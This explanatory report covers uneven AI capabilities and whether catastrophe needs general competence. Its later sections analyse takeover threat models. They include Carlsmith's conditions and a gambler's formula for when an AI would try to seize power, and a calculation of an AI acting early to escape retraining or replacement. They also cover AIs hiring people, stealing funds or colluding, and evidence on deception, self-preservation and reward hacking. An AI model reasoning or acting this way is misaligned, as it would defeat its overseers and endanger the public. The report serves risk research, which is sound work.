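It is also unclear why one factor is so dominant. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters for forecasts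 because, in a contingent world, an ability that nobody pays to improve could stay below human level while the general score keeps rising.

### How speed shortens the spread

The crossing-point formula also allows a good reply on behalf of "human level". The time between the first crossing and the last is:

years between first and last crossing = (highest g_i − lowest g_i) / growth of g per year

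In the three-task example, the first and last crossings are seven units apart, a gap that takes 3.5 years to cover at 2 units a year but only six months at 14. At the faster rate, human level would be a brief period rather than a point. Bostrom's image of a train that does not stop at "humanville" requires only that this period be brief. Growth could also start slowly and speed up later. If AI that has passed task B speeds up AI research so that g grows by 8 units a year, task C follows after six months instead of two years.

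There is some evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If a set of human lines spanned 28 points on that scale, AI would take more than four and a half years to cross them all at the slower pace and two years at the faster one.

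The period has not been especially brief so far. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's selected benchmarks, AI passed average people in late 2022, and in March the lab projected that AI would reach top performers around October 2027. That is about five years, even without the eight benchmarks that did not fit the order. The lab compared AI with different groups of people on similar tasks, so adding more varied tasks could lengthen the period further.

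*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a unit on a capability scale comes from modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. Stretching part of a capability scale would make growth there look faster and the points where AI passes people at particular tasks look further apart, but it would not change the dates when AI passes them. Those dates are therefore better evidence of compression than the slope of an index.

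Compression also happens only on tasks where scores rise with g. If a task depends mostly on something else, such as data that take years to collect, faster general progress will hardly make AI match people at it any sooner. Faster growth also does not change the order of the crossings. If task A were hacking and task C were the judgment needed for good safety research, AI would still match people at hacking first, and people would have six months instead of three and a half years to prepare for what came next.

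## Why are AI abilities uneven, and will the gaps close?

AI abilities are uneven largely because training is uneven. Models improve fastest where examples are plentiful, a computer can check the answers, and a developer expects to profit from the result. Poor memory and weak perception also cause gaps. Some gaps closed within months in 2026 and others are still open, so there is evidence both for and against the view that the remaining gaps will close.

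### Rewards that need a checkable answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner contrasts them with planning children's summer holidays. A parent has to fit together camps of different lengths, their reviews, and where the children's friends are going. The task is not intellectually taxing, but it is hard to define a correct plan, so a developer has little to reward.

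The results from METR and OpenAI fit this explanation, since agents do best on software with automatic tests. But software also consists of text, exists in vast quantities and earns money, so the agents' success does not show which of these advantages matters most. Having a checkable answer is not enough to make a task easy for AI. Leading models did very badly on a July test that included counting the closed loops in a tangle of lines, even though a program that draws such a tangle can record the exact number.

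Training can also neglect skills within a single task. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect. Each input was a board with four weights placed in five slots. The network had to predict what kind of board would come next, which depended only on the total weight in the first slot and on a switch that earlier boards had turned on or off. A simple classifier fitted to the trained network's internal state got the first slot's total right 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time.

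The network's predictions were excellent on average, but on sequences Tsiokos built as a harder test, they could be about as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. Some failures remained even when the network received the exact totals, so the neglected arithmetic explains only part of the unevenness. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

### Patchy data and the Gans model

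A model can be good at one set of problems and bad at another of the same kind because it was trained only on the first. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The 15-puzzle model, which was trained on hardly any easy boards, is an even clearer example.

Missing examples would matter less if models generalized better from the examples they have. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and attributes the difference to how people and models learn. People seek out information and intervene in the world, while a language model learns mostly by predicting text that others wrote.

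Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turns patchy knowledge into mathematics. All possible questions lie on a line, with similar questions close together. The correct answer wanders up and down along the line at random, so neighbouring questions usually have similar answers, but a small step can still matter. The AI knows the exact answer at randomly scattered points and draws a straight line between them. At a distance d into a gap of length X, its expected squared error is:

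d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. It averages X/6 over a gap of length X, so longer gaps have larger average errors.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walk across is on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the walk. In the same way, users meet a model's gaps more often than a simple average over gaps suggests. If the known points are scattered randomly, the gap around a typical question is twice as long as the average gap.

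In this model, scaling means adding pylons. Doubling their number shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling raises average quality but leaves relative jaggedness the same.

That conclusion is easy to over-read. In Gans's example, a cautious user needs every span to be under 6 metres. The original bridge fails that test, but after one doubling the longest span is 4 metres and the whole bridge passes. The same happens with random gaps, if anything in a gap longer than one unit counts as unreliable:

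| Knowledge points per unit | Average gap | Average gap around a question | Questions in a gap longer than one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.3% |

The third column is always double the second, which is Gans's constant jaggedness. The last column falls quickly but never reaches zero. The gaps in this model close when measured against a fixed standard, such as the performance of a stated group of people.

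The model doesn't include a profile of human abilities, so it describes unevenness in general, not how AI differs from people. It also assumes that questions and knowledge are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. Real training data are densest on subjects that people often write about and probably ask about more often too, which would make errors less common in use than the model implies. But AI would stay weak for longer on subjects with little data. Gans notes that if the density of knowledge varied, some regions would remain hard even at large scale. Gans lists four contributions for the paper, and none is a test against a real system's errors.

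The bridge also shows how a benchmark can misdirect a developer. Adding a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span cuts the average span underfoot from 6.8 metres to 3.6 metres, while adding one in the middle of a 2-metre span only cuts it to 6.6 metres. A benchmark that counts every span equally scores both changes the same, because the average span is 3.3 metres in both cases.

### Commercial priorities and a limited training budget

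Developers also choose which gaps to work on. Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that companies concentrate on whatever is holding their products back, and cites mathematics, which improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. The evidence is mostly circumstantial because companies rarely say how they divide their training, but Claude's strength in software and relative weakness in mathematics are consistent with Anthropic's focus.

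Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, model this division. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and each step improves some abilities more than others. Shu and Wei give each ability a share of every step and add the shares up over the whole of training. If W₁ is the first ability's total, W₂ the second's, and so on for m abilities, then:

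W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ = B

B is the training budget. If it is fixed, giving more to one ability leaves less for the rest.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 units, each of which adds one point to an ability, and puts 80 into coding and 20 into planning. Coding ends up 60 points ahead. If the budget doubles and the split stays the same, coding reaches 160 points and planning reaches 40, so both abilities improve but the lead grows to 120. This is why Shu and Wei predict that scaling up under the same narrow objective will raise performance without removing the unevenness. But if people score 40 points in planning, the larger budget still brings AI up to their level.

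Training one ability can also improve another. If each unit spent on coding also added half a point to planning, planning would finish at 60 points on the original budget instead of 20. Shu and Wei call this coupling. It can also be negative, meaning that training one ability damages another. Tsiokos saw similar damage in the small networks, where a component that added up the weights perfectly began to make mistakes after a single update aimed at improving the predictions. That experiment doesn't make clear whether the two goals interfered in the way Shu and Wei describe.

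Their model assumes that training never worsens any of the abilities under study, and that each unit of training improves an ability by an amount between a fixed minimum and maximum. From this, they claim to prove that concentrated training produces uneven gains. The assumptions do not quite establish this, because they allow a unit to produce a larger gain at some times than at others. For example, an ability that gains two points from one unit improves as much as an ability that gains one point from each of two units.

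Shu and Wei list five predictions but leave the testing to others. Two of the predictions are that early concentration of training should forecast later unevenness better than model size does, and that adding a training objective for a neglected ability should revive it. Testing them would require measuring how each ability changes during training, and the results would depend on how the researchers defined the abilities. The general factor in benchmark scores is consistent with large spillovers but does not prove them.

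### Lost memories and misread pictures

Current models have a huge store of knowledge from training and can hold hundreds of pages more in the text of a conversation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, observes that no pathway connects the two, so a model loses whatever it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

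Even forgetting within a session can hurt performance. When GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, according to ARC Prize. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 98.4% at all four settings from medium to maximum. This suggests that the extra reasoning in the standard harness had made up for some of the lost memory.

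Perception is a large source of errors too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 24 models' 8,573 failed first attempts at visual tasks by cause. Mistakes in perception accounted for 53% of the failures, mistakes in inferring what the picture only implies for 41%, and mistakes in abstract reasoning for 5%. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. This agreement suggests that the cause is something the models share, such as similar data or methods, more than any one developer's priorities.

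A wrong answer about a picture does not prove that the model saw it badly. One *HumanSightBench* item shows a person facing forward but looking to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered that the person was looking at the observer. They may have missed the direction of the eyes, or registered it but relied on the direction of the head anyway. *HumanSightBench* warns that its results do not isolate perception as the cause.

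AI models are already strong at some kinds of perception. In *FlowBench* (November 2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question about real scenes. On threshold questions, such as how many objects are near another one, it got 85.6% right and people got 71.3%. People still beat all the unmodified models on simulated scenes. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but "weak perception" is too broad an explanation for the gaps. It also doesn't explain why training has produced models that judge distance well but cannot count loops.

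### The human side of the comparison

Jaggedness depends on people's abilities as well as the machine's. Evolution equipped people to recognise faces and read intentions, which is why those things feel easier than long division. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives this as part of the standard explanation but objects that AI has been matching or surpassing people at several skills that evolution favoured, including recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking.

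Evolution therefore better explains why people find it absurd when an AI fails to count coffee mugs than why the AI fails. The supply of data better explains some of Coey's examples, since the internet is full of faces and conversation. Coey suspects that scientific judgment is another evolved skill, and sees no reason why AI should not match it like the others. An AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries might still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

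### The case that unevenness will last

Toner thinks AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. She accepts that it may eventually beat people at most or all tasks. She focuses on the years before that, when the order in which AI gains abilities could affect who holds power and how AI develops next. She gives three reasons to expect lasting gaps, in addition to the difficulty of checking some kinds of work.

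One reason is that some jobs depend on knowledge that is hard to give to a model. A user can paste a whole code base into a model's input. But Toner's colleague, who manages grants at a university research centre, has to use several awkward financial portals, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to phone for an exception. An AI system built for that office would probably not work in another one.

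Another reason is that some settings contain people who want the AI to fail. A scientist wants an AI assistant to succeed, but a military system has enemies, and anyone can try to trick an agent that deals with the public. Toner's last reason is physical work, which she thinks is a bigger part of "cognitive" jobs than people assume. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for experiments, finds that they don't quite work, and builds different ones. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, but that advice would draw on forty or fifty years of handling equipment.

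### The case that the gaps will fill

Tomas Pueyo made the simplest reply in a drawing that Mollick discusses in One Useful Thing. It shows human ability staying roughly where it is while AI's grows in all directions, until AI exceeds the human level even at the things it is relatively bad at. The last column of the Gans table follows the same logic.

Others expect continual learning to fill the gaps. It would let a model keep learning from its work after its release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a dispute over how hard this is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A third group hopes automated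 AI research will close the gaps, reasoning that an AI able to improve AI could fix its own weaknesses. Toner disagrees with this group but says it may be right.

Mollick expects gaps to persist and also to close suddenly. He calls a weakness that holds back everything else a "reverse salient", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. For over a year AI had been able to condense a book into the outline of a talk, but it had to make the slides by writing code, and they came out dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could produce readable text. With it, Google's NotebookLM application began making each slide as a single picture, which made AI's older skill at outlining talks much more useful.

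A tiny remaining gap can also prevent full automation. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve systematic reviews of medical evidence in two days, work that would normally take one person about twelve years. The AI could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but the job still needed an expert.

Progress often comes in bursts in other fields too. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines records in nine fields, including superconducting materials, Formula 1 and AI benchmarks, and finds that new records come in short bursts separated by long runs of failed attempts. This supports Mollick's account of the timing, but it does not show that removing a single bottleneck sets off each burst.

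### What happened in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest case of a gap closing. In March the best of the leading models scored 0.51% on the games. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, or 13.33% on an easier public set (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a small program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set, and a combination of two Claude models scored about 99%. In August NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

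These results fit Mollick's account closely. The models already had most of the ability, and a change in how they stored and used what they had learned brought it out within months. The results don't fulfil Douglas's prediction, because the harnesses didn't change the models' parameters. They gave the models a better record of the current game, which is different from learning a job over a year.

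In the same period, the winning entry in the annual competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, Faisal reports. Both tests consist of self-contained puzzles on a screen, with definite answers and nobody trying to trick the player, so the gains on them are also what one would expect from Toner's list.

The gaps still open in late 2026 also mostly match Toner's list. Agents handle well-specified software tasks far better than ordinary office work, and their taste and judgment remain weak. The gap in counting does not fit, since counting is easy to check and needs no inside knowledge. METR has found models improving at designing evaluations, which is work without a clear answer, so a lack of automatic marking seems to slow progress without stopping it. There is much less evidence about adversaries and physical work, so Toner's argument has hardly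 been tested there.

Automated research has not had a full test either, because in September people were still choosing what OpenAI's research "intern" worked on. To fix a weakness, an automated researcher has to tell whether a change has helped, which is much easier for puzzle games than for taste. Automated research could therefore widen the gap at first between abilities that a computer can measure and those it can't.

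## Does an AI need general competence to cause a catastrophe?

An AI could probably cause a catastrophe while being worse than people at many things, but it would need more than one strong ability, or people to supply the abilities it lacked. How much more it would need depends on the size of the harm, who is directing the AI, and how far a great strength can make up for a weakness.

"Catastrophe" covers a wide range of harms. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) counts tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as extreme harm, but also the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. Even the lower end is hard to reach, since well-funded terrorist groups that try to cause extreme harm often fail. The paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous, whether or not it is generally competent, if its capabilities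 would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### Which missing abilities are reassuring

A gap in an AI's abilities makes people safer only if causing the harm requires the missing ability. An AI that never feels an emotion or appreciates a poem could still break into a computer network.

A machine may also be able to do a job without a skill that people need for it. When chess programs first beat the best grandmasters, the grandmasters probably still had better intuition about the game. The programs won because they could search through far more possible moves. Anyone who expected a machine to win only once it had all the skills of a great chess player would have predicted the win too late.

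Programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go turned out to have a weakness, something like an inability to count the stones needed to complete a loop. Once people knew about it, intermediate-level players could use it to win. The programs' strength had made up for the weakness only as long as their opponents didn't steer the game towards it. An AI that tried to seize power would also face opponents looking for its weaknesses, though they might not get many chances to find them.

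### The weakest skill and the average

The opposing argument is that a catastrophic plan requires many skills and fails if any one of them is too weak. Morris and colleagues say that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyberattack rarely depends on a single narrow skill, but combines reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They therefore expect dangerous spikes in ability to become more likely as an AI's weakest abilities improve.

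Morris and colleagues think very uneven abilities could raise some risks and lower others. A system with superhuman ability in one field and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure of Jewish legend that carries out orders without understanding them. But such a system may also be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields unless people fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues think this arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than an AI with more even abilities. They offer no measurements for either claim and ask for research on both.

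Some arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a plan requires hacking and planning, and succeeds if the combined score is at least 5. An AI scores 9 at hacking and 3 at planning. If the weakest skill decides, then:

combined score = min(9, 3) = 3

The plan fails. If strength in one skill can fully replace weakness in the other, the average decides:

combined score = (9 + 3) / 2 = 6

The plan succeeds. The geometric and harmonic means fall between these two cases.

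| How the skills combine | Score with hacking at 9 | Score with hacking at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest skill | 3 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Geometric mean | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Average | 6 | 10.5 |

The first rule is the only one under which poor planning protects people no matter how good the AI becomes at hacking. If one ability can substitute even slightly for another, as with the harmonic mean, a large enough strength in one can make the plan succeed. The scores are arbitrary, and real plans probably mix the rules. An AI that is bad at choosing targets might make up for it by trying thousands, but no amount of hacking will let it do physical work that no computer controls.

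The harm also becomes easier to cause if more than one plan could achieve it. Suppose the AI scores 6 at persuasion too, and a second plan requires only hacking and persuasion. Even under the weakest-skill rule, that plan scores 6 and succeeds. Although each added requirement can only make a plan harder, the AI needs just one plan to work, so a missing skill reliably protects people only if every plan depends on it.

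A team at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction and would fail if it lacked any of them. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for ways AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, starting from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat. They found that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause, but not impossible. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the people who maintained it were gone.

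Abilities tend to rise together in AI models, which makes an AI more likely to meet all four requirements. Suppose it has an even chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all four is one in sixteen if the requirements are independent, and one in two if they are perfectly correlated.

The list is also specific to extinction. The RAND team thought a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic but would leave survivors. An AI would need to outlast its human support only to kill those survivors, so almost any lesser catastrophe wouldn't involve the fourth requirement.

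### When people supply the missing skill

Who has to supply the abilities an AI lacks depends on whether the danger is misuse (harm that people do with an AI) or loss of control (harm that an AI does against its operators' wishes). In misuse, a person can supply them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares this to a ladder. Anyone who wants to do harm already has some of the rungs, AI adds others, and the rungs still missing keep that person from succeeding.

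The hacking example works the same way. If a person and an AI share the work, each skill can come from whichever of them is better at it.

| | Hacking | Planning | Weakest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Person alone | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Person using the AI | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Neither could reach a threshold of 5 alone, but together they do, even under the weakest-skill rule. This is a best case, because it assumes that the person can direct the AI and notice its mistakes. The consultants who trusted GPT-4's fluent wrong answers in 2023 didn't notice its mistakes, and a person who scores 2 at hacking would have trouble checking an AI's hacking.

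Stuxnet, the program that the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did its damage without AI. It made no strategic decisions, because people had spent years on the planning and intelligence work.

Misuse therefore requires less from the AI and could happen sooner. But a person misusing AI faces limits that an independent AI would not. A person can direct only so many systems at once, has to communicate with accomplices, and can go to prison.

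In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI that lacks a skill can do without it, as the chess programs did, acquire it, or get somebody else to do the work. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on AI risk, gives the example of an AI that is bad at physically solving a Rubik's Cube and pays or persuades a person to solve it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it could not. Its author concedes that this is speculation that calculation could do little to prove or disprove.

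An AI that hires people to make up for a skill it lacks needs money, and it has to find the people, judge their work and hide its purpose from them. Solving a Rubik's Cube is easy to delegate because the task is self-contained, harmless and easy to check. Planning a takeover is none of these, and the planner would need to know the aim, so an AI that is weak at planning has trouble hiring people to plan for it. It could ask another AI, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, but that AI might refuse or report it.

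For this reason, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* replaces "human level" with the threshold of "strategically superhuman" agents. These would be better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action, which includes predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and making robust plans over several years. The essay argues that AI agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence before they reach human level in these skills, but probably will soon after, even if they lack other human abilities.

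A critic of the essay imagined building a small agent on a laptop, with bad aims, no restrictions and hardly any money, and assumed that humanity would survive. The author replied that strategic power includes resources, so an agent stuck on a laptop would lack it. The critic still doubted that the most capable groups of people are very powerful without resources, but agreed that a superior strategist with, say, $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage. Another reader observed that people will have AI tools too, so an AI would need to be more capable to pose a threat. The author agreed but expected AI agents to be able to copy many of the improvements.

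The threshold depends on an AI's capabilities relative to those of the society around it, so the same model could be above it one year and below it the next. The essay's threshold doesn't require general competence, but it does require an AI to plan over years among people who may resist, which is one of the kinds of planning researchers have tested least.

### Persuasion without a planner

In *Persuasion Tools*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) looked at how much harm AI could do with a single skill. He begins with another writer's prediction of systems that produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. In the subtitle, he asks whether this could mean "AI takeover without AGI or agency".

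In later comments he described how that might work. A group uses a persuasion tool to strengthen its members' existing beliefs, then uses it on others. The group grows and gains power. People do all the planning, fighting and administration, while the AI only persuades. As an extreme case, he imagined people who, as a joke, tell the tool to convince them to make as many paperclips as possible. It works, and they keep using and improving it so that they never lose interest in paperclips. He considered this version very unrealistic, but he found the version with existing ideologies realistic and thought that even an effect of a few percentage points could matter a great deal to society.

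A commenter replied that this was mostly a point about which ideas spread, and that the change would be a special worry only if persuasion improved faster than people's other skills. The commenter also thought that anyone promoting paperclips would lose out to people promoting something more appealing, and Kokotajlo agreed with that point.

Kokotajlo also decided that including "AI takeover" in the subtitle had been a mistake. He no longer remembered why he had written it. One possible reason was that takeover is only one way for humanity to pass a point of no return, and another was that an ideology that used AI to entrench itself could count as an unusual kind of takeover. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, so that public reasoning would get worse, but not massively.

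The argument shows how an AI with one skill and no goals could contribute to lasting harm. But people would have to supply everything else the harm requires, so the scenario is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

### What an AI needs to act on its own

An AI that tried to take power without human direction would need some abilities that have little to do with hacking or persuasion. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, lists them in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The first four conditions below concern the AI's ability to act as an agent, and the last two its motives.

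| Condition | How an AI, or a person, can fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| It can compare plans, choose one and carry it out | A program answers questions but makes no plans |
| Planning actually drives what it does | A model writes a good plan on request, but follows none itself |
| It sticks to the plan later | A person resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops |
| It considers seizing power as an option | Somebody asked to fetch coffee never thinks of conquering the world first |
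| It cares about causing some result in the world | An AI cares only about following a rule |
| It cares about results far enough ahead | A coding task is due in ten minutes, which leaves no time to acquire power |

An AI could meet all six conditions and still be unable to count the loops in a tangled line. Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of them. He expects companies to build agents that meet the rest, or come close, because useful assistants need most of the same properties. He is least sure about the last condition, since many valuable tasks are short.

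These conditions make a takeover attempt possible, but they don't make it attractive. Carlsmith's remaining conditions concern incentives. The AI has to prefer its best plan for seizing power to the best thing it could do without breaking the rules, given its chance of success, what it would gain, what failure would cost, and how much it dislikes the steps along the way. If it weighs these roughly as a gambler would, it makes the attempt when:

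p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > N

Here p is the chance of success, S and F are the values the AI puts on success and failure, I is its dislike of the steps involved, and N is the value of its best permitted option. Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and N is 60. If I is 0, the AI needs a chance of success above 60%. If it dislikes lying and doing harm enough to make I 20, it needs a chance above 80%.

Uneven abilities affect p and I in this calculation. Classic arguments about AI risk involve a superintelligence that can take over easily and in many ways, so its chance of success is close to 100%, and if it dislikes one method it can pick another. An AI that is strong in a few areas and weak in many others has a lower chance of success and fewer methods to choose from. If it can take over only by hacking, then good network security, or training that makes it averse to hacking, might be enough to stop it.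 Carlsmith argues that people discussing AI risk have neglected such combinations of limited options and imperfect motives.

He is less confident about a world with many powerful AIs. People might rely on some of them to restrain the others, and the situation would look dire if they joined forces. Uneven abilities would then offer less protection, because one AI's strengths could cover another's weaknesses, just as a person's strengths can cover the weaknesses of an AI they misuse.

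### The first attempt might come early

Some writers on AI risk have asked what the "minimum viable takeover AI" would look like. They suspect it could be well below human level in many mental tasks while being superhuman in others. One reason is that an AI with unusual goals may not be able to risk waiting, because further training might change its goals or its developers might replace it with a newer model.

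Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 30% chance in a year. If retraining or replacement has an 80% chance of ending its project before then, waiting gives it a 0.2 × 30%, or 6%, chance of success, so it does better to act now. If that risk is 50%, waiting gives it a 15% chance, so it does better to wait. An AI content with its permitted options would do neither.

Critics of this reasoning note that people with unusual goals rarely consider taking over the world. They trade, negotiate, campaign or write books, and an AI might do the same. The reasoning also depends on the AI having a fixed goal, since an AI that didn't mind having its goals changed would have no reason to hurry. People also disagree about how rationally such an AI would behave. One view is that early systems will be erratic, so some will try to take over too soon and others will wait too long. Another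 is that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity will be quite rational.

If the argument is right, the first attempt could come from an AI that is likely to fail, perhaps because it still has blind spots that people can exploit. That would be better than facing a superintelligence, but even a failed attempt could kill tens of thousands of people, and stopping it would not prevent a stronger AI from trying later.

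### Lists of dangerous abilities

TakeOverBench, a website run by two campaigning groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tries to help people track these risks. It starts with nine dangerous abilities listed in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, developing AI, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know that it is an AI model and whether it is being tested, and self-proliferation is its ability to spread and run copies of itself or of other AI systems. The website links some of these abilities to four takeover scenarios.

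| Scenario | Number of abilities listed | Is long-horizon planning among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 7 | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 6 | Yes |
| Collusion between AIs in powerful positions | 3 | Yes |
| Self-improvement | 1 (developing AI) | No |

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the abilities listed. If so, an AI that could not plan would be unable to carry out three of the four scenarios. The fourth lists only self-improvement, but that is a way for an AI to acquire the other abilities, and it would presumably still need several of them before it could overpower anyone.

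The lists also don't specify how good an AI has to be at each ability. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* says that nobody knows exactly where the danger lines are or, in some cases, how to measure them. The site's planning score, for example, originally reached 100% at a time horizon of eight hours. A commenter objected that METR had 40 hours in mind as a lower bound, and later called that figure an initial guess at a warning threshold. The site switched to 40 hours in January 2026, which cut the score of an AI with an eight-hour horizon from 100% to 20%.

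By November, the best models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's software tasks, close to the revised mark. That horizon is a poor guide to how near a takeover is. As the commenter pointed out, people can't really start a viable company with plans that take only about a week to carry out. An AI with the same horizon that tried something equivalent, while constantly avoiding detection, would have to use its advantages to make up for its weakness in areas such as dealing with opponents.

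Official and academic reviews have not settled the requirements either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts disagree about which combination of abilities loss of control would require, and at what level. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no consensus on which smaller skills make up each ability.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that published threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. The properties are persuasion, situational awareness, deception, self-replication, agency, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a model) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that matches the intended one only during training). The researchers rated loss of control "weakly plausible",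 which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. The evidence leaned against only one property, situational awareness, and more generous scoring could have reversed that result. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

If all eight properties were necessary, the absence of any one would rule out this kind of loss of control, as in the weakest-skill rule. Uuk and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they decline to combine their ratings because "no validated model specifies how they combine". In misuse, several of the eight would be unnecessary, since a person who wants to do harm already has a goal and can do the planning.

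## Have hacking, biology or persuasion matured ahead of general competence?

Hacking has matured ahead of general competence, at least on the technical side. By September 2026, an AI could find unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and turn them into a working attack, while the best agents still failed at much ordinary office work. In biology, models beat most experts on some written tests, but AI help gave beginners no clear benefit in a laboratory trial. Models are still poor at predicting how altered viruses and proteins will behave. In persuasion, they have an edge over ordinary people but are far from being able to convince every person of any claim.

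Researchers usually measure whether a model is ahead of the trend that earlier models set in the same field. A model can beat that trend simply because it is better at everything. There is less direct evidence about spikes, which are abilities in which a system is far ahead of its own general level.

### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could use the model on open-source code as well as their own.

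Anthropic's reason was a jump in two skills, both of which an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into an attack, for example by working out which input will make the computer run the attacker's commands.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill two months later. To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a variant of the method behind its general capabilities index. It then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

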